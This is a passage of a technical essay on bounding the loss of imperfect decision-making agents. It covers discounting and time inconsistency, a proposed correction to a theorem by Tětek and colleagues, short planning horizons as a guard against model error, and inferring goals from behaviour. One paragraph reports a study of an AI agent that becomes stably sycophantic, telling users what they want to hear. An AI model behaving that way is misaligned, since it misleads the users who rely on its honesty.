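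### Preferences that reverse

Many people say that they would prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but would take $20 now over $50 in three weeks. Lattimore and Hutter cite this as an effect that hyperbolic discounting explains and exponential discounting does not. A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward after a delay *d* the weight

1/(1 + κd)

where κ sets how steeply the weight falls. With κ = 1 and delays in weeks, and treating utility as proportional to money, the two options compare as follows.

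| Weeks until the $20 | Value of $20 | Value of $50 three weeks later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 0.13 | 0.31 | $50 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | either |
| 0 | 20 | 12.50 | $20 |

The person plans to wait for the $50 but abandons the plan in the last week, despite having learnt nothing new. An exponential discounter always compares 20 with 50γ³, however far off the choice is. With a weekly factor of 0.7, 50γ³ is 17.15, so an exponential discounter takes the $20 in both cases. This discounter is extremely impatient, since $50 a year away is worth far less than a cent to them, but they don't reverse their choice. Strotz similarly notes that an inconsistent "spendthrift" may behave more conservatively than somebody who plans consistently with a lower discount factor.

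### What inconsistency can cost

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which inconsistency is much worse than impatience. An agent may stop at any step and collect a single reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. One agent gives equal weight to the current step and the next, and none to anything later. At every step it can get slightly more by stopping at the next one, so it always waits and never collects a reward.

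An exponential agent with γ = 0.5 also has a horizon of two steps, and it takes the 1/2 immediately. For γ* = 0.99, stopping at step 9 and stopping at step 10 are both optimal, with a value of 0.83 from the first step. In this example, impatience therefore reduces the value by 0.33, while inconsistency reduces it by the full 0.83.

If costs can grow without limit, procrastination can be even worse. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) shows that an agent biased towards the present can incur exponentially more cost than necessary to reach a goal. Suppose a task costs 1 today and 50% more with each day's delay, and the agent weighs today's costs twice as heavily as later ones. Doing the task today seems to cost 2 and doing it tomorrow 1.5, so the agent puts it off. The same comparison recurs each day, and after ten days of delay the task costs about 58.

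An agent that foresees its own changes of mind can limit the damage. Strotz describes two strategies. The agent can restrict its later choices, as Strotz did when he had his nine-month salary paid over twelve months, although this meant forgoing interest he could have used. Or it can choose the best plan among those it will follow.

Lattimore and Hutter illustrate the second strategy with an agent that can take a reward of 4 at step 1 and stop, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take either 3 at step 2 and nothing more, or 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. At step 1, its weights for the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, so the patient route, with rewards of 1, 1 and 3, looks best, with a value of 2 + 1 + 6 = 9. But at step 2 its weights for steps 2 and 3 will be 3 and 1, and it will take the immediate 3. Continuing is therefore worth only 5 by the step 1 weights, and the agent should take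 the 4, which is worth 8. It would do better still if it could commit itself to the patient route.

Small inconsistencies do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss, judged by the agent's weights at the first step, is at most the sum of the changes in its weights from each step to the next, so rounding errors in a discount factor are harmless. The result also covers the planner discussed earlier, which makes a new 459-step plan at every step and is slightly inconsistent because each step brings one more future step into view. Their bound on its value loss is the total weight of steps 459 to 916, which is 0.99, far below the limit of 99 found by adding up its shortfalls.

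Their bound ignores what happens beyond the first plan, but a direct argument gives the same figure for the full value loss. After one step of a 459-step plan, 458 steps remain. The best new plan is worth at least as much as those remaining steps, because it covers one more step and utility is never negative. Since replanning never lowers the agent's expected utility, the agent gets at least as much in expectation as its first plan offered. The value of the best 459-step plan is within 0.99 of that of the best infinite one, so the planner is 1-optimal at every history and need not look 917 steps ahead.

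### What exponential discounting leaves out

Tětek and colleagues assume exponential discounting, but other consistent weights would fit into their scheme fairly easily. Kim and Lee, for instance, extend their results on learning agents to a wider class of consistent discount sequences. The worst-case derivation also carries over. One ranks the steps by the ratio of the correct weight to the agent's weight, and lets the better policy score 1 on the highest-ranked steps until these hold half of the agent's total weight. The agent's own policy scores 1 on the remaining steps.

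The derivation does not cover inconsistent agents, because it assumes that the agent's actual future is at least as good, by its own weights, as any alternative. The agent that waits forever violates this assumption, because by its weights at step 1, stopping at step 2 is worth 2/3, while what it will actually do is worth nothing. Of the four deviations, it could count only as an ε-optimiser, with ε as large as the value it loses. That label is accurate but doesn't explain the loss, since the agent picks the best plan at every step and fails only because it never sticks to one.

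If γ* is meant to be the human discount factor, and humans discount hyperbolically and therefore inconsistently, no single value of γ* is correct. Strotz concluded that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals" whose interests conflict. In practice, he would trust people to divide resources between future dates as long as none of the dates is close. For somebody with the weights in the table above, a week's delay halves the value of a reward due now, but takes less than 1% off one due in two years. A designer who inferred a weekly discount factor from this person's choices would get 0.5 in the first case and 0.99 in the second.

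## Comparing and adding the losses

An error of 0.01 can make an ignorant agent lose almost all its utility while an ε-optimiser loses almost none, but the two errors are in different units. The table lists the worst-case losses from the preceding sections, with γ* = 0.99 and a ceiling of 100. H is the horizon, 1/(1−γ), and k is −1/log₂ γ.

| Agent | Unit of the error | Largest loss | Growth with the horizon | Loss for an error of 0.01 | Error that limits the loss to 1 |
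|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-optimiser | total value | ε | none | 0.01 | 1 |
| ε-misaligned | utility per step | 2ε/(1−γ) | H | 2 | 0.005 |
| ε-ignorant | probability | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | H² for small ε | 99.5 | 0.00005 |
| Impatient | gap between discount factors | about (2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1−γ*) | H² for a small gap | 41.7 | 0.00014 |

The first row assumes an agent that is ε-optimal at every history.

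Part of the difference between the rows comes from scale. The misaligned agent's error is a hundredth of the maximum. If we set the optimiser's tolerance to the same fraction, the tolerance becomes 1 and the two losses are 1 and 2. The remaining factor of 2 comes from the doubling in Lemma 8.

A designer can use the last column to compare different kinds of error by the loss they cause. A designer who can accept a loss of 1 can allow an error of 0.005 in the utility function, or an error a hundred times smaller in the probabilities. The column doesn't show which errors to expect. Estimating a probability near one half to within 0.00005 takes roughly a hundred million observations, whereas a designer who knows γ* can enter it directly.

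The growth rates matter more as agents plan further ahead. Suppose that every error is 0.0001 and the correct horizon rises from 100 steps to 1,000, which also raises the ceiling from 100 to 1,000. The misaligned agent's largest loss stays at 0.02% of the ceiling. The ignorant agent's rises from 2% to 18%, because a wrong prediction can spoil every later step and there are now more of them. The impatient agent's rises from 0.7% to 6.5%, because a gap of 0.0001 takes one step off a horizon of 100 but 91 steps off a horizon of 1,000. (If we measured impatience by the ratio of the two horizons instead, the share would stay the same.)

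*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a similar contrast for plans of fixed length in a learned simulator. Errors in the predicted transitions distort the predicted total reward in proportion to the square of the plan's length, while errors in the reward model distort it only in proportion to the length.

### Several faults at once

An actual agent may well have all four faults together. In their Theorem 14, Tětek and colleagues limit its loss by adding up the four separate losses:

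ε + f_util + f_bel + f_disc

Here ε is the agent's tolerance as an optimiser, and the other terms are the table's formulas for misalignment, ignorance and impatience, each with its own error. Both f_util and f_bel use the agent's own γ. This version applies to an agent that cannot rewrite its policy; if the agent can, the first term grows with time.

The proof starts with a perfect agent and changes one feature at a time, keeping the earlier changes. It gives the agent the wrong discount factor, then the wrong utility function, then the wrong belief, and finally lets it choose imperfectly. The total loss can't exceed the sum of the losses from each change, and the earlier theorems are supposed to bound each of these losses.

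Tětek and colleagues also argue that the sum is not wildly pessimistic. One of the four terms must be at least a quarter of the total. Some agent with only that fault loses at least half of its term, and therefore at least an eighth of the sum. (They give a sixteenth for relative errors in belief, but that figure inherits the mistake in Theorem 11.)

### An agent that loses more than the sum

As printed, the theorem is false. Neither the counterexamples below nor the correction that follows them comes from the paper.

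Suppose there are one percept and two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The agent's utility function rates both at 0.5, an error of 0.5, so the agent is indifferent between them at every step. Its discount factor of 0.98 is also wrong, but it has no other faults. The definitions allow it to take the action worth 0 forever, which loses 100 under the correct discount factor. But f_util is 2 × 0.5 × 50 = 50 and f_disc is 41.7, so the printed sum is only 91.7.

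The theorem also fails in cases less extreme than an error of 0.5. Suppose an agent has the right utility function and belief and a tolerance of 10, but uses a discount factor of 0.98 instead of the correct 0.99. It must choose irrevocably between a future with 26 perfect steps followed by worthless ones, and a future with 26 worthless steps followed by perfect ones. With its own discount factor, it values these at 20.4 and 29.6. The difference is within its tolerance, so it can choose the first. With the correct factor, the futures are worth 23.0 and 77.0, so that choice loses 54.0, which is more than the printed sum of 51.7.

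The proof goes wrong because it adds losses measured in two different ways. The loss from impatience is measured with the correct discount factor, γ*, but the bounds on the other three losses hold only under the agent's discount factor, γ. A mistake that loses 1 unit of utility under γ can lose more under γ*, because some of the loss may fall at later steps, to which the agent gives too little weight.

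### Correcting the sum

Let s be the most that the agent can lose through its other three faults, measured by its own γ. The errors in its utility function and belief lead it to misjudge the value of a policy by at most half of f_util plus half of f_bel. By the argument of Lemma 8, the agent can lose twice this amount. Imperfect choice adds ε, because the policy it follows may look worse to it than the best one by that much. So

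s = ε + f_util + f_bel

(Adding the misjudgements before doubling also closes a smaller gap in the printed proof. That proof applies the limit for ignorance to an agent whose utility function is already wrong, and the limit then holds only as judged by the wrong utility function.)

The rest follows the derivation for impatience. Let Δₜ again be the expected utility at step *t* of the best policy by γ*, minus that of the agent's policy. The purely impatient agent's own discounting gave the better policy no advantage. With the other faults, the better policy can have an advantage of up to s:

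Δ₁ + γΔ₂ + γ²Δ₃ + … ≤ s

The loss is still Δ₁ + γ*Δ₂ + γ*²Δ₃ + … . For any positive number λ, we can subtract λ times the left-hand side of the constraint from the loss and add back at most λs:

loss ≤ λs + (1−λ)Δ₁ + (γ*−λγ)Δ₂ + (γ*²−λγ²)Δ₃ + …

Now let K be −1/log₂ γ rounded up, which is the step at which the worst case for impatience switches, and choose

λ = (γ*/γ)^(K−1)

The coefficient of Δₜ is then negative before step K, zero at step K and positive afterwards. The terms after λs are therefore largest when every Δ before step K is −1 and every Δ after it is 1. But this is exactly the worst case for impatience alone, so those terms add up to at most f_disc, and

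loss ≤ f_disc + λs

The multiplier λ is always below 2, because γ^(K−1) is greater than one half. Errors after step K would need a larger multiplier, but in the worst case the agent has already lost everything there through impatience. The correction can at most double the printed sum, so the guaranteed loss for some agent falls from an eighth of the limit to a sixteenth.

With γ = 0.98, λ is 1.41. The limit for the agent with a tolerance of 10 is then 41.7 + 14.1 = 55.8, slightly above its actual loss of 54.0. When the two discount factors are close, the correction changes the limit very little. For example, an agent with γ = 0.989, a tolerance of 1, a utility error of 0.01 and a belief error of 0.0001 has a printed limit of 11.0 and a corrected limit of 11.3.

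For the tied agent, the corrected formula gives 112, which is above the ceiling and so says nothing. A different sum does better here. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, combined a short horizon with an inaccurate model, and their argument extends to the other faults. As before, switching from γ* to γ lowers the value of a policy by at most the difference between the two ceilings. The better policy's advantage by γ* therefore exceeds its advantage by γ by at most that difference. Writing H* for the correct horizon,

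loss ≤ (H* − H) + s

For the tied agent, this limit is 50 + 50 = 100, which is exactly what it loses. Both limits are valid, so one can use the lower one. With γ = 0.98, the first is lower for s below about 20 and the second for larger s.

### When impatience improves the guarantee

Tětek and colleagues remark that adjusting the agent's discount factor can sometimes improve the guarantee, and this remains true after the correction. Consider an agent whose probabilities are off by up to 0.01. With γ = 0.99 it has no other fault, and the limit on its loss is 99.5. With γ = 0.97 it is also impatient, but the limit on the loss from its wrong beliefs, measured by its own discounting, falls to 16.3. Multiplying this by λ, which is 1.57, and adding 59.1 for impatience gives a total of about 85. The second formula gives 83.

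Even with a shorter horizon, the guarantee is weak, because it still allows a loss of up to 83 out of 100. By the second formula, lowering γ from 0.99 reduces the limit only if the belief error exceeds about 0.004. With an error of 0.001, the limit is 18.0, and any reduction in γ raises it.

Shortening the horizon can help with wrong beliefs, because the loss they cause grows with the square of the horizon. It doesn't help with the other faults. It reduces f_util only in proportion to H, and the loss from impatience more than offsets that reduction. It doesn't reduce an optimiser's tolerance at all.

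### Planning with a model learned from little data

Jiang and colleagues studied an agent that estimates a model of its environment from data, then plans as if the model were exact. They called the discount factor used in planning the "guidance discount factor", to distinguish it from the one used to measure success. They showed that a low guidance discount factor can lead to better decisions even when computing time is unlimited.

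They compared this to overfitting in statistics, where a flexible formula fits the random variation in a small sample. An agent with γ = 0 takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, so if it knows the rewards, errors in its predicted transitions don't affect its choices. As γ rises, more policies are optimal for at least one possible set of transitions, so a badly estimated model can lead the agent to choose from more wrong policies. With 10 states and 2 actions there are 1,024 policies, and at least 256 of them can be optimal when γ is close enough to 1 and the best immediate reward is not the same in every state.

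Their bound on the loss has one term for each side of the trade-off. If the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and has seen *n* outcomes of each action in each state, then with probability at least 1−δ it loses at most

(H* − H) + 2H² √( log(2NP/δ) / 2n )

where N is the number of state-action pairs and P the number of policies that could be optimal for γ. The first term shrinks as the agent looks further ahead, and the second grows. Leaving aside the logarithm, an agent that doubles its horizon needs 16 times as much data to keep the second term the same.

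*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) calculates which γ minimises this bound for random environments with 10 states, 2 actions and a correct discount factor of 0.99. The bound is lowest at γ = 0 with fewer than 50,000 samples of each action in each state, and at γ = 0.99 with more than 900,000. At γ = 0, where the agent ignores the future, the bound guarantees almost nothing, because its first term alone is 99 out of a possible 100. The paper also estimates P by generating random transitions and counting the optimal policies. The count rose gradually from 1 at γ = 0 to about 20 at γ = 0.99, and the γ that minimises the bound was not very sensitive to it.

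In experiments, intermediate discount factors do well with far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of this kind. For each, they drew 1,000 datasets of 5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories, with 10 random actions per trajectory. They fitted a model to each dataset, planned with guidance factors from 0 to 0.99 and measured the true loss with a factor of 0.99. The best guidance factor averaged below 0.65 for every dataset size and rose with the amount of data. Arumugam and colleagues replicated the pattern. The theory therefore predicts the direction of the effect correctly but is no help in choosing γ.

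Jiang and colleagues suggested choosing the planning discount factor by cross-validation instead. Their method splits the data into three parts, plans with a model fitted to two, evaluates the resulting policy in a model fitted to the third, and then rotates the parts. In their random environments, this came close to the best fixed factor at every size of dataset. The method can still fail because a model fitted to a small validation set is also wrong, and can make short-sighted policies look better than they are.

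The effect also occurs without a learned model. In another experiment, the agent had an accurate simulator but could sample only a limited number of possible futures before each action. The agent earned the most reward at an intermediate planning depth whether it sampled 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 futures, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. Looking further ahead with too few samples made its decisions worse as well as slower.

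### What a lower discount factor does to the model

Impatience protects against bad predictions because planning with γ = 0.98 gives the same policy as planning with γ = 0.99 in an altered model, where about 1% of the time the next state has nothing to do with what the agent did. That 1% adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it can't affect the choice. The other 99% of the time, the next state follows the original model, so its value gets a weight of 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98.

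It makes no difference whether the unrelated state is random or the worst one possible. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used the worst-state version to prove that a lower discount factor amounts to planning for the worst model in a certain set. An agent that discounts by 0.98 therefore behaves like one that uses the correct factor of 0.99 but expects the worst possible state 1% of the time. This doesn't cover every belief error of 0.01, because a real error may take probability only from the best outcomes, while the imagined move to the worst state takes it from all outcomes in proportion.

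Hu and colleagues tested the idea on recorded data from simulated robots, with scores that run roughly from 0 to 100. The learner had to learn only from the recordings, without trying out actions itself. In one set of tests, they mixed 50 medium-quality trajectories with up to 100 fragments of random behaviour. The table shows the scores of TD3+BC, a standard method that already discourages the learner from straying far from the recorded actions.

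| Robot | Random fragments | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0 | 62.0 | 52.2 |
| Walker | 100 | 2.1 | 46.6 |
| Half-cheetah | 0 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
| Half-cheetah | 100 | 47.3 | 46.1 |

The shorter horizon lowers the walker's score by about 10 points when the data are clean and raises it by about 45 when they are not. It makes little difference to the half-cheetah's score.

The results were even more uneven for a method with less built-in protection against straying from the data. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 raised its score from 3.6 to 97.1 on a task in which a robotic hand manipulates a pen, but only from 0.4 to 0.5 on another task for the same hand. Each score is an average over only three runs, but a difference of more than 90 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Hu and colleagues conclude that a low discount factor is a coarse tool, because the same value applies to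 every state and action, and that it performs worse than the best specialised methods.

### Uneven data

The coarseness is a particular problem when the agent knows some parts of its environment much better than others. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats the unrelated next states as imaginary observations added to the real ones. If they make up 1% of the total everywhere, an action the agent has tried 3,000 times gets about 30 imaginary observations, and one it has tried 3 times gets 0.03. A sensible correction would instead be more cautious where the agent has less data.

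Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same weakness in agents that learn values directly, without a model of the environment. For a common family of learning methods, they proved that lowering the discount factor from γ* to γ is equivalent to rescaling the rewards and the learning rate and adding a penalty of

(γ* − γ)/(2γ) × (estimated value)²

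The penalty discourages very high value estimates based on little evidence. It applies each time a state appears in the data, so it gives little protection for states that appear rarely and none for states that never appear.

Their tests on 1,000 small random gridworlds supported this. A lower discount factor helped most when the data were scarce and covered the states evenly. It also helped more when the starting state affected later states for longer, since a short record then represents the whole environment poorly. They also tested simulated robots, measuring success by total undiscounted reward. A discount factor of about 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps of experience, and lower factors were generally better with fewer steps.

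One improvement is to let the horizon vary. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns how quickly its model's errors accumulate around each state and plans fewer steps ahead where they accumulate quickly. The agent learned good policies more efficiently than the model-based and model-free agents it was compared with.

The best planning horizon can also lengthen over time. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) considers an agent that faces a series of related tasks and gets only a few observations in each. If the tasks' transition probabilities all lie close to a common average, the agent can estimate that average from earlier tasks and combine it with what it observes in the current one. Its models then improve from task to task without more data per task, and the best horizon grows accordingly. When the tasks are very similar, the part of the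 paper's bound that comes from inaccurate models shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tasks.

### When the agent cannot see the whole state

More data don't always justify a longer planning horizon. If an agent's sensors can't distinguish two states, the agent can't choose different actions in them, however well it has learned the probabilities. It then has less control over which states it reaches later, and so less reason to plan for them.

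Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, studied which features of an environment limit the loss from a short planning horizon when the model is accurate. Lefebvre and Durand extended that work to agents that only partially observe their environment. They generated 10,000 random environments with 10 states each and merged the states into fewer and fewer distinguishable observations. For each version, they found the threshold discount factor above which looking further ahead no longer changes the best policy. The threshold tended to fall as the agent could distinguish fewer states, and it was zero for an agent that could not tell any states apart.

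They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and varying amounts of sensor noise. With accurate sensors, the longest horizon did best. With moderate noise, a shorter horizon could do better. With a lot of noise, the agents failed to learn at any discount factor.

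## When one deviation looks like another

The misaligned, ignorant and impatient agents all kept the old machine, and an optimiser with a tolerance of 0.4 could have kept it too. Even a complete policy, which prescribes an action for every possible history, often fits more than one of the four descriptions. The choice of description matters because the same policy can have a tight limit on its loss under one description and a useless limit under another. It also matters to anyone inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour.

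### Imperfect choice as a wrong utility function

Mailath and colleagues proved a result about games (their Proposition 4) that simplifies when there is only one player. In that case, any deterministic policy that is ε-optimal at every history is exactly optimal for some utility function within ε/2 of the correct one. An agent that makes slightly suboptimal choices therefore behaves exactly like an optimal agent with a slightly different utility function.

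The proof constructs the new utility function by paying the agent a bonus for doing what it does anyway. It starts at some distant step T and gives each decision there a bonus just large enough that no other action would be better. It then moves back one step at a time, taking the later bonuses into account, and finally lets T grow without limit. With one player, the bonus at each history settles at the shortfall of the decision made there:

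b(h) = V*(h) − Q*(h, π(h))

To check that this works, suppose that every later history is worth V*. Following π at *h* is then worth Q*(h, π(h)) + b(h), which equals V*(h), and any other action is worth at most V*(h), so the agent has no reason to deviate.

An agent that is ε-optimal at every history never has a shortfall above ε, so every bonus lies between 0 and ε. Subtracting ε/2 from the utility of every step leaves the ranking of policies unchanged and brings the error down to at most ε/2 in either direction. (The new utilities can fall slightly outside the range from 0 to 1. Mailath and colleagues set no limits on rewards.)

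The agent that keeps the old machine gets only one bonus, 0.4 for keeping it at the first step. This makes both options worth 59.4, and after the subtraction the utility function is off by 0.2 at every step. A much smaller error would also explain the choice, since an agent that rated the old machine 0.0026 too high and a working new machine 0.0026 too low would still keep the old one. The construction guarantees that an error of ε/2 is enough, but it does not find the smallest error that would be.

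The result fails for policies that randomise. Suppose an agent chooses once between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, and takes the worse one with probability 0.01. Its expected loss is 0.01. But randomising is optimal only if both actions are equally good, which requires a utility error of 0.5 instead of 0.005. Mailath and colleagues trace the problem to strategies that give a small probability to a very bad action. They credit a referee with a possible repair, in which the agent observes a random number before acting on it. The policy is then deterministic, but it is no longer 0.01-optimal at every history, because the agent loses the full 1 after an unlucky number.

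An agent that randomises can look like a perfect optimiser whose utilities fluctuate. Economists who study dynamic discrete choice, meaning repeated choices between a few options, usually assume that people optimise perfectly but have momentary tastes that the researcher can't see. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare these models with machine learning models that infer rewards from behaviour and assume the agent gets extra reward for keeping its choices random. With a standard distribution for the hidden tastes, both kinds of model give the same choice probabilities. These follow the softmax formula, in which the odds of choosing an option rise exponentially with its value. In the example above, hidden tastes with a standard deviation of about 0.28 for each action would produce the one per cent error rate. A researcher with only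 choice data could not tell whether the agent had made a mistake or had briefly wanted something else.

Policies that are ε-optimal only from the start are the other exception. Recall the player who chooses L, worth 0, until period 459 and then R, which costs 1 and ends the game. With γ = 0.99, this plan is 0.01-optimal from the start. To make it perfectly optimal, one could raise the value of R by 0.005 and lower every later L by 0.005, but together these changes shift the comparison by only 0.505, and R is worse by 1. (The 2003 version of the paper also contains a counterpart of the result for plans judged only from the start, Proposition 3.2. With utility errors limited to ε/2 at every step, this example contradicts it.)

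### The translation weakens the guarantee

Every deterministic policy that is 0.01-optimal at every history is also the policy of some 0.005-misaligned agent, but not every 0.005-misaligned agent is 0.01-optimal at every history. A utility error of ε/2 can reduce expected discounted utility by ε/(1−γ), which is 1 for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. Treating the 0.01-optimal agent as misaligned and applying Theorem 9 would therefore give a limit a hundred times higher for the same behaviour.

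Mailath and colleagues point out that measuring the distance between utility functions by discounted totals, instead of step by step, would make the two directions match. They kept the step-by-step measure because it is easier to interpret. Another way to make them match is to measure the optimiser's tolerance per decision. The bonuses depend only on the shortfalls, so an agent whose every decision is within δ of the best is δ/2-misaligned, and both descriptions then limit its loss to δ/(1−γ).

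The translation says nothing once ε reaches 1, because any behaviour at all is consistent with a misalignment of 0.5.

### Impatience as a belief that everything will end

As Hu and colleagues showed, an impatient agent acts like a patient one that expects the worst with a small probability at each step. If the worst is the end of all utility, that probability follows from splitting the impatient agent's weight for step *t* into two factors:

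γ^(t−1) = γ*^(t−1) × (γ/γ*)^(t−1)

The first factor is the correct discounting. The second is the probability of reaching step *t* if, after each step, all utility ends forever with probability

q = 1 − γ/γ*

For γ = 0.98 and γ* = 0.99, q is about 0.0101. If the correct probability of such an ending is negligible, the patient agent's belief has an absolute error of about 0.0101.

Lobel and Parr made the same connection, starting from model error. They note that in the example that proves their bound tight, the wrong model's probability ε of entering a worthless state acts like extra discounting, with an effective factor of γ(1−ε). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0101, this factor is 0.98.

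Relabelling weakens the guarantee here too. Theorem 11 bounds the loss of a 0.0101-ignorant agent at 2 × (100 − 50) = 100, but the bound for the impatient agent is 41.7. The theorem's bound is higher because it also covers errors that favour some actions over others, while the imagined ending is equally likely whatever the agent does.

Observing an agent that learns would eventually show which description is right. If the agent is impatient because it believes everything may end, surviving for 500 steps should weaken that belief, and the agent should begin to plan further ahead. If it is impatient only because it discounts future rewards, surviving gives it no reason to change.

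The same reasoning applies to hyperbolic discounting. Suppose someone doesn't know the rate at which rewards are lost, and their beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean κ. The chance that a reward survives a delay *d* is then 1/(1 + κd), which is the hyperbolic formula. If asked today, this person would answer the earlier questions about $20 and $50 exactly as a hyperbolic discounter does, and would plan to wait for the $50 if both sums are about three years away. But after waiting three years without losing the reward, they would conclude that the risk was low and keep waiting for the $50. Researchers could therefore distinguish this person from someone with inconsistent preferences by following both for three years, but not by giving them a questionnaire on a single day.

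Impatience is much harder to represent as misalignment. To give every future the same total value as the impatient agent does, a patient agent would have to shrink the utility of step *t* by the factor (γ/γ*)^(t−1). For the numbers above, the largest error in utility is 0.63 at step 100 and 0.99 at step 460, and it approaches 1 over time. If only the ranking of policies must match, adding a suitable constant at each step halves the error, so it approaches 0.5. The error cannot be brought below 0.208 in the worst environment, because by Theorem 9 a smaller error could not produce a loss of 41.7. A discount factor that is off by only 0.01 therefore corresponds to a small error in beliefs but a very large error in utility.

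### What choices reveal about beliefs

Wrong beliefs and wrong utilities are the hardest pair to separate. Suppose an agent can hold tickets that pay out if a new machine works and tickets that pay out if it fails, and is indifferent between two of the first kind and three of the second. The agent may give the machine a 0.6 chance of working and value a payout equally in either case (2 × 0.6 = 3 × 0.4). Or it may consider both outcomes equally likely but value a payout 1.5 times as much when the machine works.

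Offering more tickets doesn't help an observer identify the agent's beliefs, because the agent's choices depend only on the product of probability and utility for each outcome. Raising a probability and lowering the corresponding utility to match would leave every choice the same. To recover the beliefs, the observer has to assume something about the agent's utilities, such as that a payout is worth the same in both cases, or learn the beliefs in some other way.

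A system with a bad model of the world can therefore look as if it has bad goals. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses an AI agent that can be honest or sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear), and that learns about the consequences using a model that cannot represent the truth. Suppose honesty earns approval with probability 0.9 and sycophancy with probability 0.6. An agent with an accurate model would choose honesty, but in the paper's model sycophancy can persist as a stable habit unless honesty earns approval more than half the time and sycophancy less than half the time. A designer who mistook the habit for a fault in the agent's goals might try to fix it by making honesty still more rewarding. That would not be enough as long as sycophancy also earned approval more than half the time.

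### Separating goals from planning

The general problem is worse because an observer may not know how the agent turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this step the planner. A planner maps a reward function to a policy, so it contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the full policy and wants to split it into a planner and a reward function.

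"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that any reward function fits any policy, because the planner could be a function that returns the observed policy whatever the reward function is. An observer who knows nothing about the planner therefore learns nothing about the reward function from the policy. If the observer acts on a guess, there is always some reward function for which the resulting regret is at least half of the largest possible.

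The obvious reply is to prefer simple explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes things worse. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The agent has no goals, and its planner always returns the observed policy.
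- The agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it actually does, and greedily maximises its immediate reward.
- The agent gets a reward of −1 for whatever it actually does, and greedily minimises its immediate reward.

Any correct explanation must contain enough information to generate the policy, and a few more lines of code can turn the policy into any of these three. So none of the three can be much more complex than the simplest correct explanation. The second is similar to, but cruder than, the construction by Mailath and colleagues, which also rewards the agent for doing what it does.

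Simplicity also fails to distinguish someone who usually gets what they want from someone who wants the opposite and almost always fails. If a planner *p* and a reward function R produce the policy, then so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward function before passing it to *p*. The second pair is only trivially more complex.

The last step of the argument is that a reasonable explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the absurd ones. This step is less secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They observe that an accurate account of even one bias needs many numerical details. For example, an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people from different cultures disagree about which behaviour is rational, and that the same person may change their mind. The mirror-image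 result doesn't depend on this step, and is already a problem for an observer who relies only on simplicity.

When an agent's planner is unknown, watching the agent in more environments doesn't rule out the absurd explanations, because they fit its behaviour in all of them. If the agent is known to be optimal, its behaviour in enough different environments does reveal its reward function, apart from harmless rescaling. To rule out the absurd explanations, the observer needs normative assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as assumptions about goals or rationality that observation alone cannot supply. They think people share such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational.

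The definitions of Tětek and colleagues can serve as assumptions of this kind. Suppose an observer knows that the agent is within ε of the best policy for its true utility function. The mirror image then fits only if the agent is also within ε of the worst policy, which is impossible when the best and worst differ by more than 2ε. Limiting the size of the errors therefore rules out the most alarming alternative. It also leaves a much smaller set of candidate utility functions, though it doesn't narrow them to one.

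### Inferring discount factors

Economists met a similar problem when they tried to estimate how patient people are. John Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone do not determine the discount factor. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that an analyst can pick any discount factor, any distribution of hidden tastes and any utilities for one reference option, and exactly one set of utilities for the other options will then fit the data perfectly.

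In particular, a model in which people ignore the future entirely can fit as well as one in which they plan ahead. In the machine example, the ideal agent values keeping at 59 and replacing at 59.4. An agent with γ = 0 that assigned an immediate utility of 0.59 to keeping and 0.594 to replacing would make the same choice. If this agent's utility function is the ideal agent's Q*, scaled down, it chooses optimally at every history, despite ignoring the future and having the wrong utility function.

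Magnac and Thesmar also showed how an additional assumption can identify the discount factor. The analyst needs two situations that have the same "current value" but different future prospects. The current value is the difference in value between choosing a given option now and the reference option next, and choosing the reference option both times, with optimal choices afterwards. Any difference in behaviour between the two situations then comes from how much people care about the future.

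Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, found that applied researchers often misread this result. Researchers typically assume that an option has the same immediate utility in two situations. This is easier to defend than assuming the same current value, which also includes later consequences, but it is a weaker assumption. Several discount factors may then fit, because an agent that cares little about a large difference in its prospects can respond in the same way as one that cares a lot about a small difference. In one of the paper's examples, with three states and two options, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 explain the same data, although they correspond to horizons of 1.5 and 20 periods.

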